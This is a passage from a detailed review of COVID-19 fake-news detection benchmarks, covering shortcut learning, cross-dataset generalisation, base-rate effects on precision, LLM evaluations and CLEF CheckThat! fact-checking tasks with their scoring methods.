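None of the 20 fully trained versions beats the fixed answer on either measure. A coin toss would also score higher than all 20 on the Alam tweets, with a macro F1 of about 43%.

### Removing 99% of the training posts

The 64 selected posts come from Bang and colleagues' attempt to fix the problem. They suspected that some training posts made the model worse at handling other kinds of tweets, and estimated the effect of each post as follows:

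1. Assign each training post its own random half of the units in the model's last layer, and let only that half learn from the post.
2. Take a labelled tweet from outside the training set, and compare the error of that half with the error of the other half, which did not learn from the post. If the half that learned from it makes the smaller error, the post was helpful for this tweet.
3. Add up the effects over many labelled tweets, remove the posts with the lowest totals, and train a new model on the rest.

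Removing 75% of the posts barely raised the score on the Alam tweets, to 38.62%. Removing 99%, which left 64 of the 6,420 posts, raised it to 54.33% but lowered the score on CONSTRAINT by more than ten points.

More than half of the improvement seems to come from training on less data rather than from choosing the right posts, since a model trained on 64 random posts scored 45.45%. The model labeled everything "real" before fine-tuning and nearly everything "fake" after training on all the posts, so training on a few dozen probably leaves it somewhere in between.

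Bang and colleagues also used labels from the set the model was meant to generalise to. They used 60 of the Alam tweets to help measure which training posts were useful, and tested on the other 200. Even so, the selected-posts model wrongly flagged 42% of the acceptable tweets, and only 24% of its flags were right, which is too inaccurate for a fact-checking desk to rely on.

Training on 64 random posts, 1% of CONSTRAINT's training data, was enough to score 89% on the test set, so most of the dataset's posts must be easy to tell apart.

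### Objections to the comparison

The sample is small, at 260 tweets. The 95% confidence interval for RoBERTa-large's accuracy of 33.85% is about 28% to 40%, so sampling error can't explain a fall from 98%. Sampling error matters more when comparing the weak systems. The 200 tweets used for the 64-post models include only 28 false ones, and recall varied by around nine points between training runs.

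The labels also mean different things. The Alam annotators did not check the claims, so even a perfect fact-checker would probably not score 100% on their tweets. But RoBERTa-large could have been mostly right only if about 172 tweets that annotators found credible were false, which is hard to believe.

The share of fake posts also differs, at 48% in CONSTRAINT and 14% among the Alam tweets. The lower share reduces precision, but it does not explain why the system flagged about 80% of acceptable tweets, because that rate does not depend on how many tweets are fake. With 48% fake posts and the same error rates, the system's macro F1 on the Alam tweets would have been about 51%.

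More likely, the model learned to recognise the official announcements in CONSTRAINT's real class and to classify everything else as fake. The Alam tweets had at least 500 retweets each and could come from anyone. The most frequent words in the Alam "real" class include "#coronavirus", "people" and "virus", all of which are also on CONSTRAINT's list of frequent words in fake posts.

### What happens when fake posts are rare

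The share of fake posts becomes a serious problem for good systems too. If a share s of all posts is fake, and a system catches a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the real ones, its precision is

precision = r × s / (r × s + f × (1 − s))

CONSTRAINT's winning system misclassified 1.3% of the test posts. The table shows what would happen with 10,000 posts if the system had that error rate on each class. The last column shows the same calculation for the organisers' word-based baseline, using its error rate of 6.7%.

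| Share of fake posts | Fake posts caught | Real posts flagged | Winner's precision | Winner's F1 for "fake" | Baseline's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 4,738 | 68 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| 14% | 1,382 | 112 | 92.5% | 95.5% | 69.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 129 | 43.4% | 60.3% | 12.3% |

If only 1% of claims were false, more than half of the winner's flags would be wrong. The winner scores only modestly higher than the baseline on the balanced test, but at 1% its flags would be right more than three times as often as the baseline's.

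The real share of false posts depends on which posts a platform screens. Of the 504 widely shared tweets that Alam and colleagues labelled in their pilot, 37 (about 7%) appeared to contain false information, not counting the ones they were unsure about. The share could well be lower in a random sample of all COVID-19 posts.

If 1% of the posts in a stream are fake, a system with the winner's recall must wrongly flag no more than about 0.11% of real posts to reach 90% precision. That is roughly one false alarm among the 1,120 real posts in CONSTRAINT's test set. A test set of this size is therefore too small to show whether a system is good enough for the stream, even if its posts are typical of those in the stream. An operator could raise the threshold for flagging and accept lower recall, but choosing the threshold would also take a much larger sample of real posts.

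### Shortcuts and the system that beat the winner

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without bearing on whether the claim is true. Das, Basak and Dutta (2021), in *A Heuristic-driven Ensemble Framework for COVID-19 Fake News Detection*, show how much of the CONSTRAINT test a program can solve from names and links. In the competition, their ensemble of four language models scored 98.31%. They had removed user names and links from the text. After the competition they brought these back as rules:

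1. For each user name in the training posts, count how many of the posts containing it are real and how many fake.
2. If a new post contains a name whose training posts were more than 88% real or more than 88% fake, give it that label.
3. Otherwise apply the same rule to the website that the post links to.
4. If neither rule applies, use the ensemble's answer.

The score rose to 98.83%, which is about 25 errors instead of 36. The winner made three more errors, too small a difference to show a real advantage. Most of the improvement over the team's own ensemble came from the links, since the website rule alone gave 98.78% and the name rule alone 98.36%. The 88% threshold is essential, because the score fell to 95.28% when the rules followed even a slight majority.

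The counts explain why this works so well:

| Name or website | Training posts | Share labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| news.sky | 274 | 100% |
| medscape.com | 258 | 100% |
| thespoof.com | 253 | 0% |
| newsthump.com | 68 | 0% |
| theguardian.com | 6 | 17% |
| Indian health ministry's account | 162 | 96% |
| @DrTedros, head of the World Health Organization | 110 | 100% |

The Spoof and NewsThump are satirical sites, and together they account for about one link for every ten fake training posts. The Guardian's low figure is based on six posts and reflects how the organisers collected fake posts more than the newspaper's accuracy.

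A post's source can be a shortcut or legitimate evidence, depending on the case. People reasonably trust a health ministry more than an unknown account, because the ministry has staff who check figures and a reputation to lose. A link to a satirical site is strong evidence that a story is not literally true. A platform that knows the source of a post should take it into account.

Das and colleagues take names from the text of a post, so a name may belong to someone the post only mentions. Their rule would label any hoax that tagged @DrTedros as real. In one example they present as a success, a post invites people to a live discussion of COVID-19 with the account @drsanjaygupta. The ensemble labelled the post real, and the name rule changed the label to fake, which matched the gold label. An invitation makes no claim that could be false, so the rule produced a correct label without detecting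 any misinformation.

Source rules also fail when a trusted account makes a mistake. About six of the 162 training posts naming the Indian health ministry were fake, and the name rule would label all similar posts real. CONSTRAINT can't measure this failure when the mistake is an official account's own, because the gold label would probably still be "real" and a system that spotted the mistake would be marked wrong.

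*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* tested several dozen datasets for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each. If so few words predict the label much better than chance, a model can score well without understanding any claim. Two COVID-19 datasets, CoAID and MM-COVID, failed this check, while FakeCovid passed.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, tested how detectors perform when a shortcut learned in training no longer works. For instance, most false items in a training set sounded negative and most true items positive, while the test set had the opposite pattern. On Twitter 16, a rumour dataset, the language model DeBERTa was 25% accurate after this kind of training, compared with 75% after training on a random sample of the same size. On a set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, its accuracy fell only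 from 96.1% to 90.2%. These test sets are very small, and the second drop is consistent with three more errors among 51 posts.

In a harsher version, Wan and colleagues had a language model rewrite the texts so that word choice matched the label in the training data but contradicted it in the test data. DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. Mistral, a general language model that answered from a prompt without training on the datasets, had no chance to learn the shortcut and stayed at about 54%, which is barely better than guessing. Real posts would rarely reverse a pattern so completely, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of accuracy on real posts.

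### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Studies from the next two years suggest that Bang and colleagues' result extends beyond their two sets. Suprem and Pu (2022), in *Evaluating Generalizability of Fine-Tuned Models for Fake News Detection*, fine-tuned CT-BERT separately on nine datasets, most about COVID-19, and tested each model on all nine. The models averaged an F1 of 0.86 on the datasets they were trained on and 0.55 on the others.

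One of the nine, which they call "cov_fn", is probably CONSTRAINT. They cite it to a later paper by Das and co-authors, and its size fits. The model trained on it scored 0.96 on its own test set. Its scores elsewhere were:

| Test set | F1 |
|---|---|
| COVID-19-Rumor, social media posts | 0.67 |
| Tweets on hydroxychloroquine as a treatment | 0.57 |
| COVID-19 articles | 0.57 |
| Titles of the same articles | 0.57 |
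| Articles from a Kaggle collection | 0.53 |
| Titles from the same Kaggle collection | 0.52 |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 0.46 |
| CoAID, news summaries | 0.20 |

Some of these tests are not entirely fair. The hydroxychloroquine dataset records whether a tweet is for or against the drug, and CMU-MisCov19 originally had 17 categories. There is no reason to expect a model trained to tell fake from real to do well on either. CoAID is a fairer test because its labels are also true and false. It produced the worst score.

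Suprem and Pu found that models did better on unfamiliar datasets whose texts resembled the training posts. They therefore had the system withhold its prediction when a text was too far from the training examples, or when the nearest group of examples had a different label. For a model trained on COVID-19-Rumor, this raised F1 on CoAID from 0.40 to 0.76. This could be useful if a person handles the unlabeled posts, but its value depends on how many there are, and the paper's results give only F1.

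Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, ran a similar test with twelve models and five datasets, one of them about COVID-19. The transformers did best on the data they had trained on, but mostly scored close to 50% F1 on other datasets. Older methods seemed to do better on those other datasets, especially AdaBoost, which combines 50 simple rules, each based on one word. After training on any of three general or political news datasets, it scored at least 74.8% on the COVID-19 set.

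AdaBoost may have held up well mainly because few of the COVID-19 titles contained any of the words it uses. Depending on the training set, only 12% to 26% did. All the other titles got the same answer, which Iceland infers was usually "true". About two thirds of the items in that dataset are true, so if the F1 is for the true class, as the high values suggest, always answering "true" would score about 80%.

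*Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ashok and colleagues, 2021) compared 15 models on five COVID-19 datasets, training each model afresh on every dataset. It therefore tested whether one type of model is best everywhere, and none was, rather than whether a trained model can detect false claims outside its own dataset. CT-BERT, the favourite at WNUT and CONSTRAINT, had the best macro F1 on CMU-MisCov19 (0.58) but the worst on COVID19FN, a set of fact-checked news (0.40, against 0.83 for the best model). A score of 0.40 with two classes is so low that CT-BERT's training may have failed.

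### Large language models

A large language model that answers from a prompt was not trained on CONSTRAINT's labelled posts as the 2020 systems were, so it has less opportunity to learn to associate official bulletins with the label "real". It can also draw on information about vaccines and viruses in its training data.

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4 on two datasets that Suprem and Pu also used. The two papers' results are only roughly comparable, because the papers may have used different items and label schemes.

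| Dataset | CT-BERT trained on this dataset | CT-BERT trained on each of the other eight, average and range | GPT-4 from memory | GPT-4 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | 0.97 | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.84) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| COVID-19-Rumor | 0.83 | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.67) | 0.66 | 0.63 |

GPT-4 did somewhat better than the average CT-BERT model trained on other datasets, but much worse than CT-BERT trained on the dataset being tested. CT-BERT's use of shortcuts may explain part of the second gap, at least on CoAID, which failed the keyword check.

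The scores also understate what GPT-4 could do. Two experts read its explanations for 70 MM-COVID answers that had been scored as wrong, and agreed that 39 were valid and three were invalid. In a sample from 29 datasets, annotators found that at least half of the claims could not be assessed without searching for evidence.

Tests of newer models on health posts give higher scores, though on other datasets:

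- *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) tested models on Portuguese WhatsApp messages about vaccines. Given only a few labelled examples, GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 0.786 and GPT-5.2 had 0.780. This was statistically level with the best conventional classifier.
- *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 models on 390 Reddit posts about cancer. GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted F1, 0.896, against 0.891 for the much older GPT-4o. That gap amounts to about two posts, and each model had six tries with different numbers of examples.
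- *VaxGuard* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.88 for GPT-4o on COVID-19 vaccine misinformation, but language models had written the texts, which may be easier to recognise than what people post.

On these health posts, a language model given at most a handful of examples does about as well as earlier systems trained on hundreds or thousands. That would help at the start of an epidemic, when there are few labelled posts. This result does not show that the models would score 98% on CONSTRAINT or do well on the Alam tweets.

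The advantage also depends on the task. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 900 Reddit comments to test how well models classified people's responses to false claims, not whether a claim was true. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro F1 of 0.62, and the best language model given no examples, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. Knowing the medical facts probably helps less on this task than seeing how the annotators applied the categories. Detectors on real platforms usually have to find a claim before they can check it, and *RELIANCE* (2026), on reproductive health, found that most models were much worse at finding the errors in a long text than at checking one given claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception and kept most of its performance.

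Some recent papers still use the old design. *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection* (2026) pooled data from the AAAI 2021 competition, presumably CONSTRAINT, with another COVID-19 collection, and split the pool into training, validation and test sets. *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) reports high accuracy for GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a dataset of COVID-19 tweets. As in 2021, a high score in this kind of test doesn't show whether a system would detect false claims in other posts.

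### Claims newer than the model

Good results on COVID-19 claims are hard to interpret because a model may have learned the answers in training. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, both came out years after the best-known COVID-19 vaccine rumours. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* suggests that up-to-date knowledge matters little, since the two models scored almost the same, but both could already have learned about those rumours.

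Testing on later claims, the obvious remedy, does not necessarily require a system to have new knowledge. For example, a post in 2026 may repeat a 2020 rumour about vaccines. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after six models' training data ended. Some of the claims concerned old events or established policies, and the models could check others by combining facts from their training data.

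LiveFact, the monthly benchmark by Xu and colleagues, avoids much of this by using current news. The best of 22 models scored 72.4% when labelling claims about events in November 2025 as real, fake or ambiguous. The models received evidence with each claim, and the claims covered general news, so the result is only a rough guide to performance on health rumours.

LiveFact also shows that the right answer can depend on when a claim is checked. In one part of the test, the right answer is "ambiguous" whenever the evidence available so far cannot settle the claim. With evidence from at least three days before the event, 3,698 of the 4,392 claims are ambiguous. Three days after the event, 1,489 are. A detector built to answer only "real" or "fake" would have to guess on most claims at the earlier date.

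*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* describes how Facebook removed posts saying that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory in April 2020, then allowed them again in May 2021 because the idea had begun to attract serious attention. A model that judges the claim now may be relying on later developments in the debate that nobody could have known about in April 2020.

The paper also measured the effect of evidence published after a claim. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence from the web, accuracy was 78.2% using only documents known to have existed when the claim appeared, and 84.4% with no date limit. About half of the 6.3-point gain came from evidence published after the claim. The rest came from documents of unknown date, which the limit had also excluded. On another dataset, where little of the evidence was newer than the claims, the date limit made almost no difference.

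The paper's masking test does not clearly separate memory from reasoning. The model classified "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" as true with complete confidence, then as false with equal confidence once placeholders had replaced the names. The reversal suggests that the model had memorized the answer, but the software had also labelled COVID-19 as a person. The altered claim therefore described a vaccine to fight a person, and "false" may have been a reasonable classification.

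## Competitions that score evidence as well as labels

The CONSTRAINT systems used only the text of a post, and they did well partly because official bulletins and debunked rumours differ in wording. Some competitions require a system to look the claim up, as a fact-checker would, by finding a document that bears on it. The system may also have to give a verdict based on that document.

The idea is older than the COVID-19 competitions. *Overview of the CLEF-2019 CheckThat!* (2021) describes a task in which teams ranked web pages by how useful they were for checking a claim, picked out useful passages, and used them to judge whether the claim was true. So few teams attempted the last step that the organisers could not study whether the pages helped.

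### The steps of a fact-check

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) adds writing an article about the result as the fifth step in CheckThat!'s fact-checking pipeline. The table applies the five steps to one of the lab's example posts, about a Monash University study in the journal *Antiviral Research*. According to the post, a single dose of the drug ivermectin could stop the coronavirus growing in cell culture.

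| Step | What a system should produce | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim detection | A decision that the post makes a claim worth checking | F1, or average precision for a ranked list |
| Retrieval of earlier fact-checks | Published fact-checks about ivermectin and COVID-19 | Precision at k, average precision |
| Evidence retrieval | The Monash paper, or other studies of the drug | Mean reciprocal rank, recall at k |
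| Verification | A verdict such as true, false or conflicting | Macro F1, or a joint score with the evidence |
| Writing | An article that explains the verdict and cites its sources | Automatic measures, or the opinion of readers |

A high score on one step is weak evidence of a high score on the others. The ivermectin post describes its source correctly, so a system that returns the Monash paper gets full marks for retrieval. But the paper's cell-culture result does not show whether the drug helps patients, which is what most readers would want to know.

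### Scoring a search

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. If three of the first five fact-checks are about the right claim, precision at 5 is 0.6. This measure works badly when only one document is correct, because precision at 5 can't exceed 0.2 and is the same whether that document comes first or fifth.

CheckThat! therefore scores the search for a single paper by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each post, a system earns 1 if the right paper comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. MRR@5 is the average over all posts, with 0 for any post whose paper is not in the first five. If the right paper comes first for one post, second for another, fourth for a third and is missing from the first five for a fourth, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0) / 4, or 0.44.

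Recall at k is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the first k results. It suits claims with several pieces of evidence, but it can't reach 1 when more than k documents are relevant. If ten documents are relevant, recall at 5 can't exceed 0.5.

### One score for evidence and verdict

A system that guesses "false" for every rumour may get many verdicts right without finding any evidence. FEVER, a competition first held in 2018, was designed to give such a system no credit. Hafid, Kartal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Scientific Web Discourse* that teams had to retrieve evidence from Wikipedia for human-written claims. Teams labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

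The FEVER score counts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if it is correct and the system also returns at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. A correct "not enough info" needs no evidence. For four claims, the scoring might look like this:

| Verdict | Evidence | Accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: refuted | Complete | 1 | 1 |
| Correct: supported | One of two necessary sentences missing | 1 | 0 |
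| Wrong | Complete | 0 | 0 |
| Correct: not enough info | None needed | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.50** |

Exact matching works for FEVER because its evidence comes from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. AVeriTeC's evidence comes from the web, where two good pages may express the same fact in different words. The original AVeriTeC score therefore measures how similar a system's question-and-answer pairs are to the annotators', and a correct verdict counts only if the average similarity reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, a correct verdict counts when the similarities are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3, but not when they are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2.

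Both scores reduce the reward for unsupported guessing, but neither shows that the system used its evidence to reach the verdict. A system could guess from the claim's wording and separately attach a relevant page. Running it again without the evidence would show how much its verdicts depended on that evidence.

### Finding the paper behind a post

In 2025, 177 teams registered for CheckThat! and 83 took part (Alam, Struß and colleagues, 2025, *The CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*). Task 4 covered posts about science. In Task 4a, a form of claim detection, teams decided whether a post contained a scientific claim, referred to a study, or mentioned something else connected with research, such as a scientist or university. In Task 4b, they had to find the paper that a post mentioned without linking to it.

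All of Task 4b concerned COVID-19 research or closely related work. Its 15,699 posts referred to 7,718 papers in CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research. The organisers found the posts using a trained classifier and data from Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research (*NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing*, 2025). It is less clear how much of Task 4a concerned COVID-19. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Parikh, Truong and colleagues, 2025) traces its data to a collection of COVID-19 tweets, but the organisers' examples are about deaf cats, teenage smoking and breakfast at McDonald's.

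Ten teams entered Task 4a. The best macro F1 was 0.800, only slightly above the 0.767 of the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a relative of BERT). Large language models did well on one of the task's three questions, whether a post refers to a study. In *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025*, Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu (2025) had five models discuss each post and vote. Their system came first on that question but eighth and ninth on the other two. Parikh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o mini, though their development set had only 26 posts that referred to a study.

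Both teams' scores also fell from about 0.86 on the development set to about 0.77 and 0.76 on the test set. The two sets evidently differed, since half of the test posts contained a scientific claim, compared with 19% of the development posts. The baseline's score fell by a similar amount, so overfitting by the two teams is not the most likely explanation for the drop.

Thirty teams took part in the paper-search task in 2025. It ran again in 2026 as Task 1, with posts in German and French as well as English. CheckThat! Lab's *Task 1* page lists 37 teams.

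| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers to search | 7,718 | 10,000 |
| English test posts | 1,446 | 6,076 |
| Word-matching baseline, English MRR@5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Best English MRR@5 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The baseline in both years is BM25, which scores a paper by the words it shares with the post. Like TF-IDF, it gives rare words more weight, but it also adjusts for the length of the text. The 2026 baseline score comes from one team's own version, described in *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (Rashid, Baniya and colleagues, 2026), so the two baselines may differ in details such as text cleaning. The best system closed about 44% of the gap between BM25 and a perfect score in 2025, and about 56% in 2026. That suggests progress, although the posts and papers also changed.

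The 2026 winner, Claim2Source, averaged 0.763 over the three languages. Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026*, describe how it searches:

1. A language model translates German and French posts into English.
2. A second model turns each post and paper into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system keeps the 100 papers closest to the post.
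3. A third model reads the post together with each of these papers and ranks them again.
4. A large language model compares the top ten and moves the one that best supports the claim to first place.

On the validation posts, the third step, re-ranking, raised the average score from about 0.64 to 0.74. In 2025 the team came 12th with the same kind of model for the second step but no such re-ranking in its final system, so re-ranking is a plausible reason for its rise.

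Rashid and colleagues' results on the English test posts show more clearly how much each component helped. BM25 alone scored 0.502, and combining it with a search by meaning gave 0.558. The score rose to 0.644 when a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rated each of the top 50 papers from 0 to 10. The right paper then came first for 58% of the posts and was missing from the top five for 26%. The ratings took 303,800 prompts and about 11 hours on two graphics processors.

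Language models were less dominant in 2025. Hafid and colleagues report that these models did not always beat smaller fine-tuned models as re-rankers, and the second-placed team used two of the smaller type. The winner did not publish a paper, so its method is unknown.

The 2026 ranking has some of the same weaknesses as the older ones. Claim2Source led the runner-up, Outsider, by 0.0017 in English, equivalent to moving about ten of 6,076 papers from outside the top five to first place. Outsider was ahead in German. Rashid and colleagues' team entered only the English part and received −1 for the missing languages, so it ranked last overall despite having the 12th-best English score.

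### Numerical claims

Numbers can make a misleading claim look credible. Alam, Struß and colleagues cite a post that exaggerated a clerical correction by saying the CDC had quietly deleted 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website. In the 2025 task on numerical claims, teams received each claim with up to 100 pieces of evidence and labeled it "true", "false" or "conflicting". Venktesh, Setty and colleagues (2025) counted 258 runs from 13 teams. The best macro F1 in English was 0.595. The winning team, LIS, used one language model to break claims into questions, used those questions to search for evidence, and fine-tuned another model to give the verdict.

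In the 2026 version, the organisers also tried to score reasoning. For each training claim, they had GPT-4o mini write 20 reasoning traces, short arguments that end in a verdict. Teams had to rank the traces and then give their own verdict. Struß and colleagues planned to average each team's rank on macro F1 with its rank on recall at 5 for the traces.

The trace score doesn't measure whether a trace's reasoning is sound, because a trace counts as relevant if it leads to the correct verdict. If a claim is false because it gives the wrong year, a trace that concludes "false" from a misread table counts as much as one based on the year. A system can therefore get a good trace score by predicting the correct verdict and ranking five traces with that verdict at the top, regardless of their arguments.

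One entry seems to have worked in roughly this way. In *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, Sinha and Shrestha (2026) describe a fine-tuned language model that takes the claim and a trace's verdict as input, and they don't mention it reading the evidence or the argument. They compare it with a simple word-based classifier that does read both.

| English test set | Language model | Word-based classifier |
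|---|---|---|
| F1 "true" | 72.42 | 70.44 |
| F1 "false" | 88.77 | 87.88 |
| F1 "conflicting" | 12.74 | 18.02 |
| Macro F1, as published | 58.98 | 58.78 |
| Recall at 5 | 24.77 | 22.21 |

The language model's three class scores average 57.98, not 58.98, so one of its figures is probably a misprint. If the macro F1 is wrong, the word-based classifier gave slightly better verdicts. Either way, the classifier did about as well as the language model, apparently without seeing the evidence. This shows that a system can still get a respectable score here from the claim's wording, as at CONSTRAINT. It doesn't show that evidence is useless, because the classifier was much simpler than the language model.

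The recall figures are also hard to interpret. If each test claim had 20 traces, five picked at random would include a quarter of the relevant ones on average, however many there were. Random order would so score 25% if every claim had at least one relevant trace, and less if some had none. Nobody can tell whether 24.77% is better than chance without knowing what share of claims had a relevant trace.

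### Writing the article

In Task 3 of the 2026 lab, the system receives a claim, the fact-checkers' verdict and the documents they consulted, and writes an article with citations. It doesn't have to find evidence or decide whether the claim is true.

Nine teams took part. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes the system that came third, which used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The organisers' baseline was a single prompt to GPT-5-mini, a more powerful model.

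| Measure | Baseline | Third place |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment: does the article agree with the fact-checkers' own? | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage: how many of the supplied sources does it cite? | 0.329 | 0.902 |
| **Mean** | **0.272** | **0.428** |

Evidence coverage accounts for 92% of the gain in the mean. Part of the coverage gain came from a sentence the program added to the end of articles, listing sources it had supposedly consulted but could not access. An earlier step had discarded these documents as empty or irrelevant. Truong and Tian acknowledge that the sentence was meant to raise the citation scores and does not reflect real use of the sources. They also added missing citations automatically, without checking that the source supported the text.

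If the baseline had cited every source in such a list and its other three scores had stayed the same, its mean would have been 0.440, higher than the third-placed system's, even though the change would not have helped readers. A measure that also checked whether each cited document supported a specific sentence would be harder to exploit, but a person or a program would have to make that judgement for thousands of sentences.

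Organisers increasingly use language models to make such judgements. Struß and colleagues planned a secondary ranking in which a model compares two teams' articles and picks the better one. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn the results into a score for each team, with more credit for beating a highly rated opponent. This is much cheaper than paying fact-checkers to read every article, but the model may favour fluent writing or a familiar style, and another model might rank the teams differently. Comparing a sample of its choices with those of professionals would show how reliable it is.

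In earlier work, *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues built a system that imitates how fact-checkers plan, write and edit. It beat several earlier text generators, but fact-checkers found its articles considerably worse than those by experts.

### Missing labels and the contents of the index

Of the 2025 and 2026 tasks, the search for a paper best avoids the old shortcuts. Recognising the style of a health agency doesn't help a system choose among 10,000 papers. Names still help, because a post may mention a journal or university, but these are legitimate clues to the source.

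The gold labels are incomplete in a different way, because each post has only one correct paper even though others may report the same finding. Hafid and colleagues did this deliberately, since they wanted the paper the post was most likely based on. But several papers may fit a vague post about "a Stanford study". If a system ranks an equally plausible paper first and the gold paper second for 10% of posts, its MRR@5 drops by 0.05. That is twice the gap between first and third place in English in 2026, though a flaw that affects all systems equally would not change their order.

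FEVER and AVeriTeC have a similar problem, since annotators can't mark every useful page. Organisers can collect the top results from all teams and have people judge the unlabelled ones. This helps with the current entries, but a later system may find good evidence that no earlier team returned, and it would count as wrong.

The result also depends on which papers the system can search. The 2025 collection consisted entirely of papers that the posts referred to, so every post had a matching paper. A real user would search a far larger literature, and some posts cite studies that don't exist. A system that always returns five papers can't indicate that there is no match, and MRR@5 doesn't measure that ability.

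For numerical claims, the organisers took evidence from search engines and excluded fact-checking sites so that systems could not copy a published verdict. The results could still have included news reports about the fact-check. The organisers stored the results, so all teams could work with the same pages. A system that searches the live web may find a correction published since its last run, and its score may rise without any change to the program, as accuracy on AVeriTeC rose without the date limit. To compare two live systems fairly, organisers would have to run them at the same time and keep a copy of every page they used.
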